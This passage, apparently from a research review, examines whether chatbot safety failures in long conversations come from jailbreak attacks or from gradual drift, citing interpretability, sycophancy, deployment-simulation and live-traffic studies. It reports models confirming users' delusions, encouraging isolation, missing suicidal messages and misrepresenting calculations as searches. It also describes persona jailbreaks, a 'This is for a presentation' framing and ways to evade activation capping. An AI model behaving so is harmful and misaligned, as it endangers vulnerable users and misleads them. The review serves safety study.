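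Deference is a third possibility. Training rewards answers that people like, so a model may give way to someone who insists or agree with someone who wants agreement.

Finally, instructions may influence the model less as the conversation gets longer. A system prompt that made up half the text at the first reply may be a tiny fraction of it by the fiftieth.

| Mechanism | Prediction for a hostile user | Prediction for an ordinary user |
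|---|---|---|
| Consistency with earlier replies | Safety falls after the first concession, even if later messages are mild | Safety falls after the first bad reply, whatever caused it |
| Departure from the assistant persona | Safety falls when the user gives the model another character | Safety falls in some kinds of conversation and not in others |
| Deference | Safety falls when the user insists | Safety falls when the user wants agreement |
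| Fading instructions | Safety falls with length, whatever the user writes | The same fall at the same length |

These mechanisms can work together. A model that defers once has then made a concession, which it may stay consistent with.

### Longer text with nothing harmful in it

The prediction about fading instructions is the easiest to test, because a researcher can lengthen the text with harmless material. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Refusals Fail* with four models acting as agents, meaning they could use tools such as a simulated search engine. The team gave the models harmful tasks, including fraud and disinformation, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles or descriptions of other tasks.

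Random padding raised refusal rates in some models and lowered them in others. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the text grew. (Its final rate is about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but the results section describes a fall by half.) GPT-5 refused at a very high rate throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less at first, then much more as the text approached the model's limit.

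When models refused less often, they did not necessarily give more help with harmful tasks. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even the harmless tasks, so it was useless to an attacker. DeepSeek-V3.1 is slightly more worrying because it completed somewhat more of the harmful work with up to 50,000 tokens of padding.

Padding a single request isn't the same as holding a long conversation, but if length were the main cause of erosion, the four models should at least have changed in the same direction. The timing doesn't fit either, because most of the fall that Salmani and Lewis measured came within six replies. That is probably only a few thousand tokens, less than the amount of padding needed to have much effect.

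Models do seem to follow written instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises 2024 work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who found that models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that the model attends less to the system prompt as other text accumulates. The paper also reports another team's finding that models return to their default behaviour when they lose track of a user's instructions. A safety-trained chatbot refuses harmful requests by default. Losing track of instructions could therefore weaken the extra protection that a company adds through a system prompt, but it poorly explains why a model would stop making refusals it learned in training.

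In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) stopped a long coding session at 12 points and asked an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text that matched the session in length and structure. Models tended to give the usual disclaimer that they have no preferences after the filler, but many named a favourite after the real session. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like the answers were, the scores of 17 of 23 models differed by at least 0.3 points between the two conditions.

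When the team extended the work to 57 sessions, shuffled text from a real session and text from an unrelated session had about the same effect as the session itself, while meaningless text did not. Content therefore mattered more than length, though the exact history mattered little. The size of the effect is less certain, because scores from different judge models across all 57 sessions differed even in direction, and the combined score from two of them was indistinguishable from zero. The behavior studied, a preference for Python, is also not a safety failure.

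### How the Assistant Axis is found

The most direct evidence for a shared mechanism comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026), a study involving researchers from Anthropic. The study used three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, because outsiders can inspect their internal calculations.

Each layer of a model represents every token in a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A list of numbers can be treated as a point in space, and the difference between two points is a direction. The researchers looked for the direction that separates a model's activations when it acts as its normal self from its activations when it plays someone else.

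They had each model play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. For each character they wrote five different instructions and asked the same 240 questions under each, which produced 1,200 answers. A judge model identified the answers in which the model had really taken on the role. The researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get a single point for the character. They then asked the same questions while the model behaved normally. The axis is the difference between two averages:

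v = (average for the normal assistant) − (average for all the fully played characters)

To locate a reply on the axis, the researchers multiply each number in its activations, h, by the matching number in v and add the results. A high value of this projection, ⟨h, v⟩, means the model is close to its normal assistant character.

This calculation would produce some direction even if the model didn't represent the distinction, so the team checked it in two ways. The first was principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the direction along which the characters differ most, without using information about which one is the assistant. In all three models, that direction was similar to the axis, with consultants and reviewers at the same end as the assistant and ghosts and bards at the other.

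The researchers also changed the activations directly while the model was writing, a technique called steering. When they pushed the model away from the assistant end of the axis, it was more likely to claim to be the character it was playing, sometimes with an invented name and birthplace. When they pushed it towards the assistant end, it gave fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks. The axis therefore affects behaviour, at least in these models.

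### Drift without a jailbreak

Lu and colleagues next had other models play ordinary users in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. For each subject they invented five users and gave each one 20 topics, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 exchanges. One user was a perfectionist graduate student who wrote to the chatbot late at night when no therapist was available. The team repeated the experiment with three different models as the user, and a person read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

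The models stayed near the assistant end throughout the coding conversations. They mostly did so in the writing conversations too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked for particular literary voices. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three models moved well away from the assistant end, whichever model played the user. None of these users attempted a jailbreak. The tested models also had no system prompt, so a system prompt losing its influence can't have caused the drift.

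Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models in character. The models drifted when users disclosed something painful, asked for a distinctive voice, or pressed the model to describe its own inner experience.

In a persona jailbreak, an attacker makes the same change on purpose by telling the model to be someone who would help, such as a criminal or an extremist, and then asking a harmful question. Lu and colleagues tried 1,100 of these jailbreaks across 44 kinds of harm. The jailbreaks succeeded 65.3–88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Without the persona, the same questions got harmful answers only 0.5–4.5% of the time.

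To test whether distance from the assistant end of the axis predicts harm, the researchers ran two-exchange conversations with Qwen. The model first answered a harmless question while playing one of the 275 characters, then received a harmful question. The first reply's position on the axis correlated moderately with the rate of harmful second replies (r = 0.39–0.52), which means position accounted for about 15–27% of the variation.

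How harmful the answers were depended on which character the model played, as well as how far that character was from the assistant persona. An angel and a demon were about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies close to the assistant persona rarely preceded harmful ones. Leaving that persona seems to make harmful answers possible, but it doesn't determine whether they occur.

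This experiment assigned the characters openly, so it is closer to a jailbreak than to drift. It doesn't show that a model that has drifted in a conversation about grief will explain how to build a weapon. The evidence that natural drift leads to harm comes from three simulated conversations. In one, a user came to believe that Qwen was waking up and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen was cautious at first but ended by calling the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Qwen encouraged a traumatised user to rely on it alone. In the third, Llama failed to recognise a suicidal message and responded with approval.

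### Activation capping

If leaving the persona causes harmful replies, then keeping the model in it should prevent them. Lu and colleagues tested this with activation capping, which changes the activations at a layer according to the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here τ is the lowest position the researchers allow on the axis, and v is scaled to have length 1. If the reply is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the reply is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to bring it back up to τ.

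This example uses two numbers, though real activations contain thousands. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), τ = 3 and h = (1, 2). The position is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, which is 0.8 below the limit τ. The rule therefore adds 0.8 × v = (0.48, 0.64), and the new activations are (1.48, 2.64). Their position is 0.6 × 1.48 + 0.8 × 2.64 = 3, which equals the limit. With h = (3, 2), the position would be 3.4, and the rule would not change the activations.

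The team capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The best settings reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% according to the paper, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and a few rose slightly.

A 60% reduction from success rates of 65–89% would still leave 26–35% of attacks succeeding. The researchers also appear to have chosen the best settings using the same tests on which they report the result, which tends to make the result look better than it should. They set τ close to the average position of an ordinary assistant reply, so the cap probably adjusts many harmless replies too, even though Anthropic describes it as a light touch.

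The researchers reran the three drift conversations with the cap on, using the same user messages. Qwen no longer endorsed the delusion, and it gently suggested that the isolated user seek contact with other people. Llama treated the suicidal message as a sign of serious distress. The best argument for a shared mechanism is that the same intervention helped with both jailbreaks and drift. But three conversations are too few to estimate a success rate. The user messages were also fixed in advance, whereas a real user might have reacted to the more cautious replies by pushing harder or leaving.

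Ding and colleagues later tried to undo their coding-session drift by steering Qwen 3 32B along the same axis. The model's position on the axis recovered, but its answers did not become more assistant-like, and their scores fell slightly. The study steered at one middle layer instead of capping eight later ones, and it measured stated preferences instead of harm, so this isn't a failed replication. But the result does suggest that the model's position on the axis can return to normal when its behaviour hasn't, which is a reason not to rely on the axis alone as a warning signal.

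### Build-up over time or the latest message?

Lu and colleagues found that a user's latest message predicted the position of the model's next reply on the axis much better than it predicted the change from the previous reply. They made both predictions from numbers that represent the message's meaning. These accounted for 53–77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53–0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change (R² of 0.10). This is evidence against the model moving a little further with every message, as the word "drift" implies.

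The results look more like a model responding afresh to each message than one moving a step further each time. If the steps accumulated, the results should have been the opposite, with the message determining the size of each step and the model's position depending on all the steps before it.

One of the jailbreak conversations supports this. Qwen began by playing an information broker who helped with insider trading, a role far from the assistant end. The user then asked several ordinary practical questions, and Qwen moved back towards its normal character without any correction. When the user next made a harmful request, for a forged passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

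But a high R² doesn't rule out an effect of conversation history. The conversations covered four very different subjects, and a message about code is easy to tell from one about trauma. Much of the 53–77% may reflect the subject, which stays the same for a whole conversation. The latest message also reflects earlier ones, as when someone writes "only you understand me" because of what the chatbot said before. A regression within a single subject, with the earlier messages included, would be a better test.

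Other experiments change the history and keep the latest message the same. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that, in attacks, cutting the earlier conversation made models less likely to comply with an identical final request.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test without an attacker in *DelusionEval*. They replayed 589 pieces of real conversation from 18 of the users in the Stanford logs and had newer models write the replies. They then included more of the original conversation before each piece. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm after a suicidal message rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

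Some of this effect remained after the team adjusted for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. An extra 100 messages raised delusional replies by about 4 points and romantic or similarly intimate ones by about 6, so consistency with earlier bad replies can't be the whole explanation. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or on direct help with harm.

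These figures may be biased because only pieces from late in a long conversation have 350 earlier messages to add, and those pieces may be harder for a chatbot to handle. The researchers don't make clear whether the 30.0% baseline covers the same pieces. The added messages were also full of the user's beliefs and distress, so the test measures the effect of that content as well as length.

The same replays show that a model doesn't have to continue the way an earlier model began. Given the same histories, GPT-4o produced delusional replies 50.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 15.6%. In Anthropic's prefilled tests, models also differed widely in how well they recovered.

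Even a harmless exchange can change a model's later behaviour in unexpected ways. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a sales technique in which someone makes a large request, expects a refusal and then asks for something smaller. In a comparison condition, each model first answered one harmless related question, and all nine models became less likely to comply with the smaller request. They should have become more likely to comply if they were simply staying consistent with having helped. Refusing a large, unrelated request first made Claude Opus 5 about 17 points more likely to comply and five other models 12 to 31 points less likely. Consistency with past concessions may still matter, but helping once doesn't always make a model more likely to help again.

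Mehta and colleagues' analysis of the Stanford logs suggests how the two sets of results might fit together. They estimate that the influence of one delusional reply on the chatbot's later replies halves about every 2.5 replies, so only about 6% is left after ten. But the chatbot kept producing new delusional replies before the influence of earlier ones had faded. On average, this accumulated influence tripled the odds of another delusional reply, enough to raise a 7% chance to about 19%.

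A conversation can therefore get steadily worse even if the model's own mistakes affect its later replies only briefly. With an ordinary user, much of what looks like a gradual change inside the model may come from the user and chatbot reacting to each other. A hostile user doesn't need this feedback, because they can write a message that shifts the model's behavior whenever they like.

### Giving way to pressure

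Deference could also connect attacks and drift. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested whether a less sycophantic model refuses more harmful requests. They trained three Qwen models on flattering answers. In one version, they added an activation pattern linked to sycophancy during training, so that the models would learn less sycophancy themselves, and then removed the pattern.

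In the largest model, this version was 62% less sycophantic than the ordinary one, but it refused direct harmful requests only 2.1% more often. The smallest model refused less often than before. Adding random patterns sometimes increased refusals just as much. Sycophancy is therefore probably not the main reason these models answer plainly harmful questions.

The results changed when Wang and colleagues added a sentence urging the model to comply. Ordinary training on flattery then greatly weakened refusals, and the less sycophantic version of the largest model recovered about 95% of the loss. They tested selected versions of each model on single messages, so this may not hold throughout a long conversation. Still, it suggests that sycophancy matters most when someone presses the model to comply, which an attacker does deliberately and a desperate person may also do.

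Ordinary use can make a chatbot more deferential even when the user isn't pressing it to agree. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compared answers given with no history, with invented history, with a real user's history and with a stored profile of the user. Models tended to agree more when they had information about the user, though not all of them did. This may be enough to reinforce a user's false belief. In the simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, even a low level of sycophancy made delusions significantly more common among trusting users of a chatbot that stated only facts.

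### Attacks that need no drift

Some attacks work without any of these changes. An attacker may try different requests until one succeeds, as Wei and colleagues' results suggested. A harmful request can also look like an ordinary technical question, and technical questions kept Lu and colleagues' models firmly in their assistant character. A cap on the axis would do little against a request that the normal assistant answers because it fails to detect the harm.

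Lu and colleagues tested capping against a fixed list of jailbreaks written before the cap existed. An attacker who knew about the cap could look for a request that works without moving the model along the axis. A distressed user has no reason to look for one, so capping might still protect them after attackers had found a way around it.

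## How often does each occur in ordinary use?

In one large sample of ChatGPT traffic, about 9 replies in 100,000 gave unsafe help with self-harm or reinforced a delusion. Chatbots write so many replies that even this low rate produces a large total. The main studies of real use don't measure how often people attempt a jailbreak.

The published rates also can't all be compared directly with one another, because some are shares of weekly users, some of conversations and some of single replies.

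### Users who show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of a crisis, or of unhealthy attachment, when they use ChatGPT.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These rates count users whether or not the model responded well, so a person who writes about suicide and gets an excellent answer is still part of the 0.15%. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. At that scale, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Some people appear in more than one row.

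The two columns together give an idea of how concentrated the signs are. If 0.07% of users send the 0.01% of messages that suggest psychosis or mania, someone in that group who writes as much as the average user shows signs in about one message in seven. (The same sum doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI counted only explicit signs for users but also implicit ones for messages.)

OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms from its detection system to find enough of the real cases, and that small changes in method can alter such low rates a lot.

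The company also said that an update to GPT-5 had reduced the share of live replies that fell short of its standards. The reduction was about 65% for mental health and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. It didn't give the rates before or after the update. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%, so these figures don't show how often ChatGPT failed.

The reliability of over 95% that OpenAI reported for long conversations doesn't show how often failures occur in ordinary use, because OpenAI had picked those conversations as likely to go wrong. Its chart of the results covers conversations in which users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. Some of those users may have been pushing past refusals, as Adam Raine allegedly did, so the test doesn't separate drift from deliberate attacks.

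### Unsafe replies in live traffic

The best figures for actual failures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI. They sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking from two weeks in March 2026 and used a judge model to label one reply in each. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies, with the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and the team's forecast for GPT-5.4.

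| Unsafe reply | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages harmful dependence on the chatbot | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Gives unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Helps with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
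| Contains prohibited sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |

Even samples this large contain few cases of the rarest failures. A rate of 3.7 per 100,000 in a sample of 700,000 is about 26 replies. The GPT-5.2 sample had only about 200,000 conversations, and its self-harm rate is based on about 10 replies, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance. The rise in replies that encourage dependence, from about 25 to about 225 in a sample three and a half times the size, is much too large to be due to chance.

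Williams and colleagues also found that rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. Two weeks in March may therefore not represent the rest of the year.

The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, business accounts, software that uses the API, and conversations with attached files. It also covers only the "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. Most of the chats in the Stanford logs of harmed users were with GPT-4o, which isn't a Thinking model, and people who want company may well prefer a quicker and chattier model.

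The rates aren't broken down by the user's intent or by the length of the conversation. A breakdown by length would be easy to add, because OpenAI presumably knows where in the conversation each sampled reply came. The team chose messages at random from all eligible traffic, so long conversations contributed in proportion to their length. Sorting the labels by position would give a first estimate of s(n), the safe-response rate at turn n, in real use. That estimate would still need to be corrected for changes of subject and for differences between people who stay and people who leave.

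### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI uses these live measurements to check a method called Deployment Simulation, which it described in June 2026. Before anyone outside the company has used a new model, the method estimates how often the model will fail.

The researchers cut off a recent ChatGPT conversation after a random user message and have the new model write the next reply. They repeat this with many conversations, then search the replies for new kinds of bad behaviour, and a judge model labels each reply for the known kinds. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast of how often that failure will occur in public use. Once the model is public, the same judge labels real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

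They measure the error as a ratio, with the larger rate on top:

error = max(forecast ÷ actual, actual ÷ forecast)

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts of how often behaviors would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 models. An error of that size could mean a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies and an actual rate of 15, or the reverse. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which the model does sums with its web browser and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues had forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2.

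The simulation predicts the direction of a change better than its size. In 13 cases, the rate of some prohibited content changed by at least half from one model to the next, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts did so in 7, about what chance would give. But many rates hardly change between models, and for GPT-5.4, only 11 of the simulation's 20 category predictions were more accurate than assuming no change.

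OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at exactly that rate would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000 messages, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all. Much rarer failures can still matter, because a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten cases a day of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

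The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, published in July 2026, is the most recent with figures for mental health. OpenAI replayed real GPT-5.5 conversations with both models and compared the results. It predicted that unsafe mental-health replies would fall from 0.03% of replies to 0.02%, and that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. It found no other significant change in prohibited content. Its statistical test would flag about one comparison in ten even if nothing had changed, and OpenAI didn't adjust for making several comparisons, so one of these two changes could easily be noise.

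The starting rate of 0.03% for GPT-5.5 is about six times the live rate that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4. Some of that increase may be real, because GPT-5.5 also did much worse on OpenAI's difficult mental-health test. But OpenAI had substantially changed its simulation in between, and says the newer GPT-5.5 figures aren't comparable even with its own earlier forecast for the same model.

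### A new model in an old conversation

When OpenAI simulates a new model's reply at turn 60 of a conversation, the 29 earlier replies come from the old model. Suppose the new model is slightly more flattering. In real use, it might praise a user's theory at turn 4, the user might send a bolder version at turn 5, and by turn 60 the two might be planning to alert the government. In the simulation, the user's later messages respond to the old model's more sober answer at turn 4. The simulation therefore misses any erosion that the new model's own earlier replies would have caused.

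The error can also go in the opposite direction. If the old model had been encouraging the user for weeks, the new model would take over a conversation that might never have developed if it had been used from the start.

Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts in early experiments. They also estimated an upper limit on the average error from using an older model's conversations. They had GPT-5.4 write replies in old GPT-5.2 conversations and in its own, with everything else in the simulation the same. The failure rates in the two sets differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most, and other flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors.

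This result is reassuring about ChatGPT traffic as a whole, but less so about very long conversations. If most of the sampled replies came early in their conversations, when the model had little history to influence it, even a strong effect at turn 100 would barely change the average. Changes in what users asked about between the two periods could also have affected the comparison.

Harmful dependence is the failure in the table that most plausibly builds up over time, and its forecast was among the least accurate. The simulation predicted a slight fall from GPT-5.2, but the live rate rose to three times the forecast. The older model's history could account for some of this gap, but not all of it if its effect was at most a factor of 2.5. The study doesn't explain the gap.

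The live rates don't have this problem because they come from conversations in which the new model wrote its own earlier replies, so they include any erosion those replies caused. But OpenAI doesn't report the rates by position in the conversation, so readers can't separate erosion from failures that would have happened at turn 2.

### Worst-case tests and live measurement

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) distinguishes the company's difficult tests from its measurements of live traffic. It describes the test conversations as closer to a "worst case". They are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models. Live measurements show how often a problem occurs in practice and pick up changes in how people use the model, but the rates are very uncertain when the trial is small.

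Difficult tests and live measurements sometimes show opposite changes. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the difficult test of emotional reliance, but OpenAI reported, with high statistical confidence, an improvement in early live measurements.

The disagreement was larger and more worrying for GPT-5.4. On OpenAI's tests with simulated users, the share of replies that broke its policy on emotional reliance fell from 4.7% for GPT-5.2 to 1.5% for GPT-5.4, but in live traffic the rate rose to about two and a half times its previous level. The tests and the live measurements may have used slightly different versions of the models, and the judges may have applied different standards. Still, a developer that relied on the difficult test alone would have concluded that this kind of drift was becoming less common.

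Test results and forecasts for live traffic can agree on direction but differ greatly in size. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 95% less often than GPT-5.5 on the difficult mental-health test, but was forecast to fail about 40% less often in live traffic. The new model may have improved most on the kinds of conversation that OpenAI chose to test, which are a small part of what people write. Or the judge may wrongly flag a small, constant share of harmless replies, which would keep the live failure rate from falling much further even if the model improved.

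### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The largest study of another company's chatbot is by Sharma and colleagues, including two researchers from Anthropic. They analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website from one week in December 2025 to estimate how often Claude might lead people to believe false things, hand over their moral judgments or act against their own values. They call all three "disempowerment".

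A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of its ratings were within one step of the human's.

The most common severe problem was "reality distortion potential", which Opus 4.5 found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In severe cases, Claude confirms a delusional belief or supplies fabricated information. In one group of conversations, Claude told users that coincidences and technical glitches proved they were under surveillance, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Claude rarely fabricated information outright. Usually the user stated a belief and asked Claude to confirm it, Claude did, and the user built on the answer.

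About 1 conversation in 300 contained signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Like OpenAI's figures for weekly users, this describes the user's condition rather than a model failure. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day behaved like Claude and had similar users, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user.

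"Potential" means the conversation could mislead someone, not that it did. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief and in some cases acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. The researchers consider this a lower bound, since people who act on a false belief often don't tell Claude afterward. Dividing 0.048% by 0.076% doesn't show that most severe cases did harm, because the researchers also looked for signs of harm in conversations they had rated as moderate.

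The rates differ widely between subjects. Some form of moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health. It appeared in less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of use. The divorced woman in the earlier example would face a much higher risk than the average Claude user.

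Claude's 0.076% is also not comparable to the 0.005% of GPT-5.4 replies that reinforced a delusion. The Claude figure is a share of whole conversations, which may contain dozens of replies, and it covers fabricated information as well.

### What the Claude study shows about length

Sharma and colleagues don't give rates by conversation length in their main results, but they looked at how the problem changed within a conversation. Reality distortion got worse over time in most of the groups they examined, as Claude endorsed more beliefs or a more extreme version of the same one. The pattern was usually steadier for moral judgments and personal decisions, where users kept returning for another verdict or script.

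This is some of the best evidence that delusional conversations escalate in ordinary use, not only among people who have come forward as victims. It doesn't establish erosion, because the users' claims also grew bolder. A model wrote these descriptions from summaries of groups of similar conversations, which the researchers say weren't always faithful to the originals.

Users had rated a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was lower than average only when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, for instance after sending a message Claude had written for them.

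A company can't estimate the rate of drift from complaints, because many of the people affected are pleased with the conversation. Training the next model on their high ratings could make the problem worse.

### Slingshot AI's audit of its own chatbot

People who use a chatbot designed for mental health are more likely to mention suicide or self-harm than the average ChatGPT user. Slingshot AI, which makes one such chatbot, Ash, audited 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, so this is largely a company's assessment of its own product, though an ethics board at New York University approved the study.

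Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot itself should respond to signs of risk, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and shows a banner with crisis resources when it detects danger. A judge model flagged 800 of the 20,000 conversations for possible suicide or self-harm content. The classifier had caught 456 of these. Two psychologists read the remaining 344 and found real risk in 80. Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80.

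The remaining three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user had typed only the letters "SH" in the last message. In another, Ash calmed the user down but didn't mention a helpline, and the user later thanked Ash.

The three failures are 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations, or 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged. Neither figure is quite the rate at which the system fails people at risk, because many of the flagged conversations contained no real risk. The team also calls its estimate a lower bound, since the psychologists didn't read the conversations that the judge had passed. For December, they read only conversations that the judge had flagged in at least three of four attempts, which made subtle cases easier to miss.

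The audit's definition of failure is also narrow. A conversation counted as a success if the user received crisis resources from either layer, even if Ash had written something harmful underneath the banner. The published results don't show whether failures were more common late in a conversation.

Stamatis and colleagues contrast the low failure rate in real use with much higher rates in published tests, where Ash directly answered 11% of a set of questions about suicide. This contrast is weak evidence on whether Ash behaves better with real people than with testers, because every question in that set was about suicide, while most of the 20,000 real conversations weren't. Some of the questions were also harmless, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate.

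### Attempts to break the safeguards

Estimating the frequency of attacks in the same way would require dividing the number of jailbreak attempts, including failed ones, by the number of conversations. None of these studies reports that figure, and some exclude the people who would make such attempts.

Sharma and colleagues' first filter removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. Their 0.076% should therefore contain few skilled attackers, though it may include curious testers and distressed users who pushed past a refusal. The main results don't include the number of conversations this filter removed, which would have suggested how common harmful requests are. Even that number would mix people who tried to trick Claude with people who simply asked for help with something harmful.

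Williams and colleagues sorted unsafe replies by content, not by how the user obtained them. GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 replies, but the user may have used a jailbreak, asked directly or been writing a thriller. The same uncertainty applies to the 3.7 per 100,000 that gave unsafe help with self-harm. The sample may also include few attackers, because someone planning a crime has good reason to use a temporary chat or to stop OpenAI from using their data.

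The researchers had a model guess whether real conversations were tests of the chatbot, and it labeled 5.4% of them as tests. Many of those users seemed to be trying out what the chatbot could do or asking for help with homework, so this figure isn't a count of attackers.

In tests by Stamatis and colleagues, Ash gave a harmful response to 0.4% of a set of prompts about self-harm and suicide. When the testers followed up with "This is for a presentation", the rate rose to 10%. Even crude attempts like this would be worth counting, because their effect on real failures depends on how many people make them. The audit of 20,000 conversations doesn't include that number.

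Companies have two other sources of data, their classifiers and their records of banned accounts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes both but doesn't report how often a classifier blocks a reply or how many accounts the company bans.

Counts of blocked requests would need careful interpretation. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and that they hinder some legitimate users. The number of blocked requests would have risen sharply when the new safeguards arrived even if the number of attackers had stayed the same. The classifiers also miss some of the cases they are meant to flag. On a set of difficult examples, the system caught about 95% of such cases in biology and 81% in cybersecurity.

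The number of bans is an even less accurate measure of attempts. OpenAI may close an account after a pattern of suspicious requests, so one ban can follow an afternoon of attempts or months of them, and one person can have several accounts. An attacker whose method works without triggering a classifier may never appear in the figures.

Outsiders could count jailbreak attempts in public chat logs such as WildChat, which contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 by people who got free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to let researchers publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations to see whether they could forecast failures without OpenAI's private data. The average error was 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent ChatGPT traffic. They didn't count how many users were attempting a jailbreak. A count from WildChat would cover old models and people who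 knew that others might read their conversations, so it would be at best a rough guide to how often users attack chatbots today.

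## Can the share of failures due to attacks be calculated?

The calculation is simple, but it requires knowing how many conversations contain an attempt to break the safeguards, and none of the main studies of real use provides that number. Invented numbers can still show how much the answer depends on that figure, on what gets counted and on the judge model's mistakes.

### The formula

Let f_a be the number of attacks in some period, and p_a the share of them in which the chatbot gives an unsafe reply. Let f_o and p_o be the same two numbers for ordinary conversations. Then

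attack share = (f_a × p_a) / (f_a × p_a + f_o × p_o)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a million conversations include 2,000 attacks and 30,000 long emotional conversations. The chatbot fails in 30% of the attacks (600 failures) and 1% of the emotional conversations (300 failures). Attacks then cause 600 of the 900 failures, or 67%.

If there were only 500 attacks, they would cause 150 failures and the share would be 33%, even though the model behaves exactly as before. At 1,000 attacks, or one conversation in a thousand, attacks and drift would cause the same number of failures. A researcher who knew only that there were between 300 and 3,000 attacks could say only that the share was between 23% and 75%.

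This example also assumes that the other 968,000 conversations never fail. Because this group is so large, a failure rate of just 0.05% would add 484 failures and lower the attack share from 67% to 43%.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), recommends a similar calculation, multiplying the share of harmful test prompts that a model doesn't refuse by how common such prompts are in real chats. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts, and about 0.05% of queries in the public WildChat logs concerned self-harm. Multiplying these gives about one unsafe reply per 100,000 queries.

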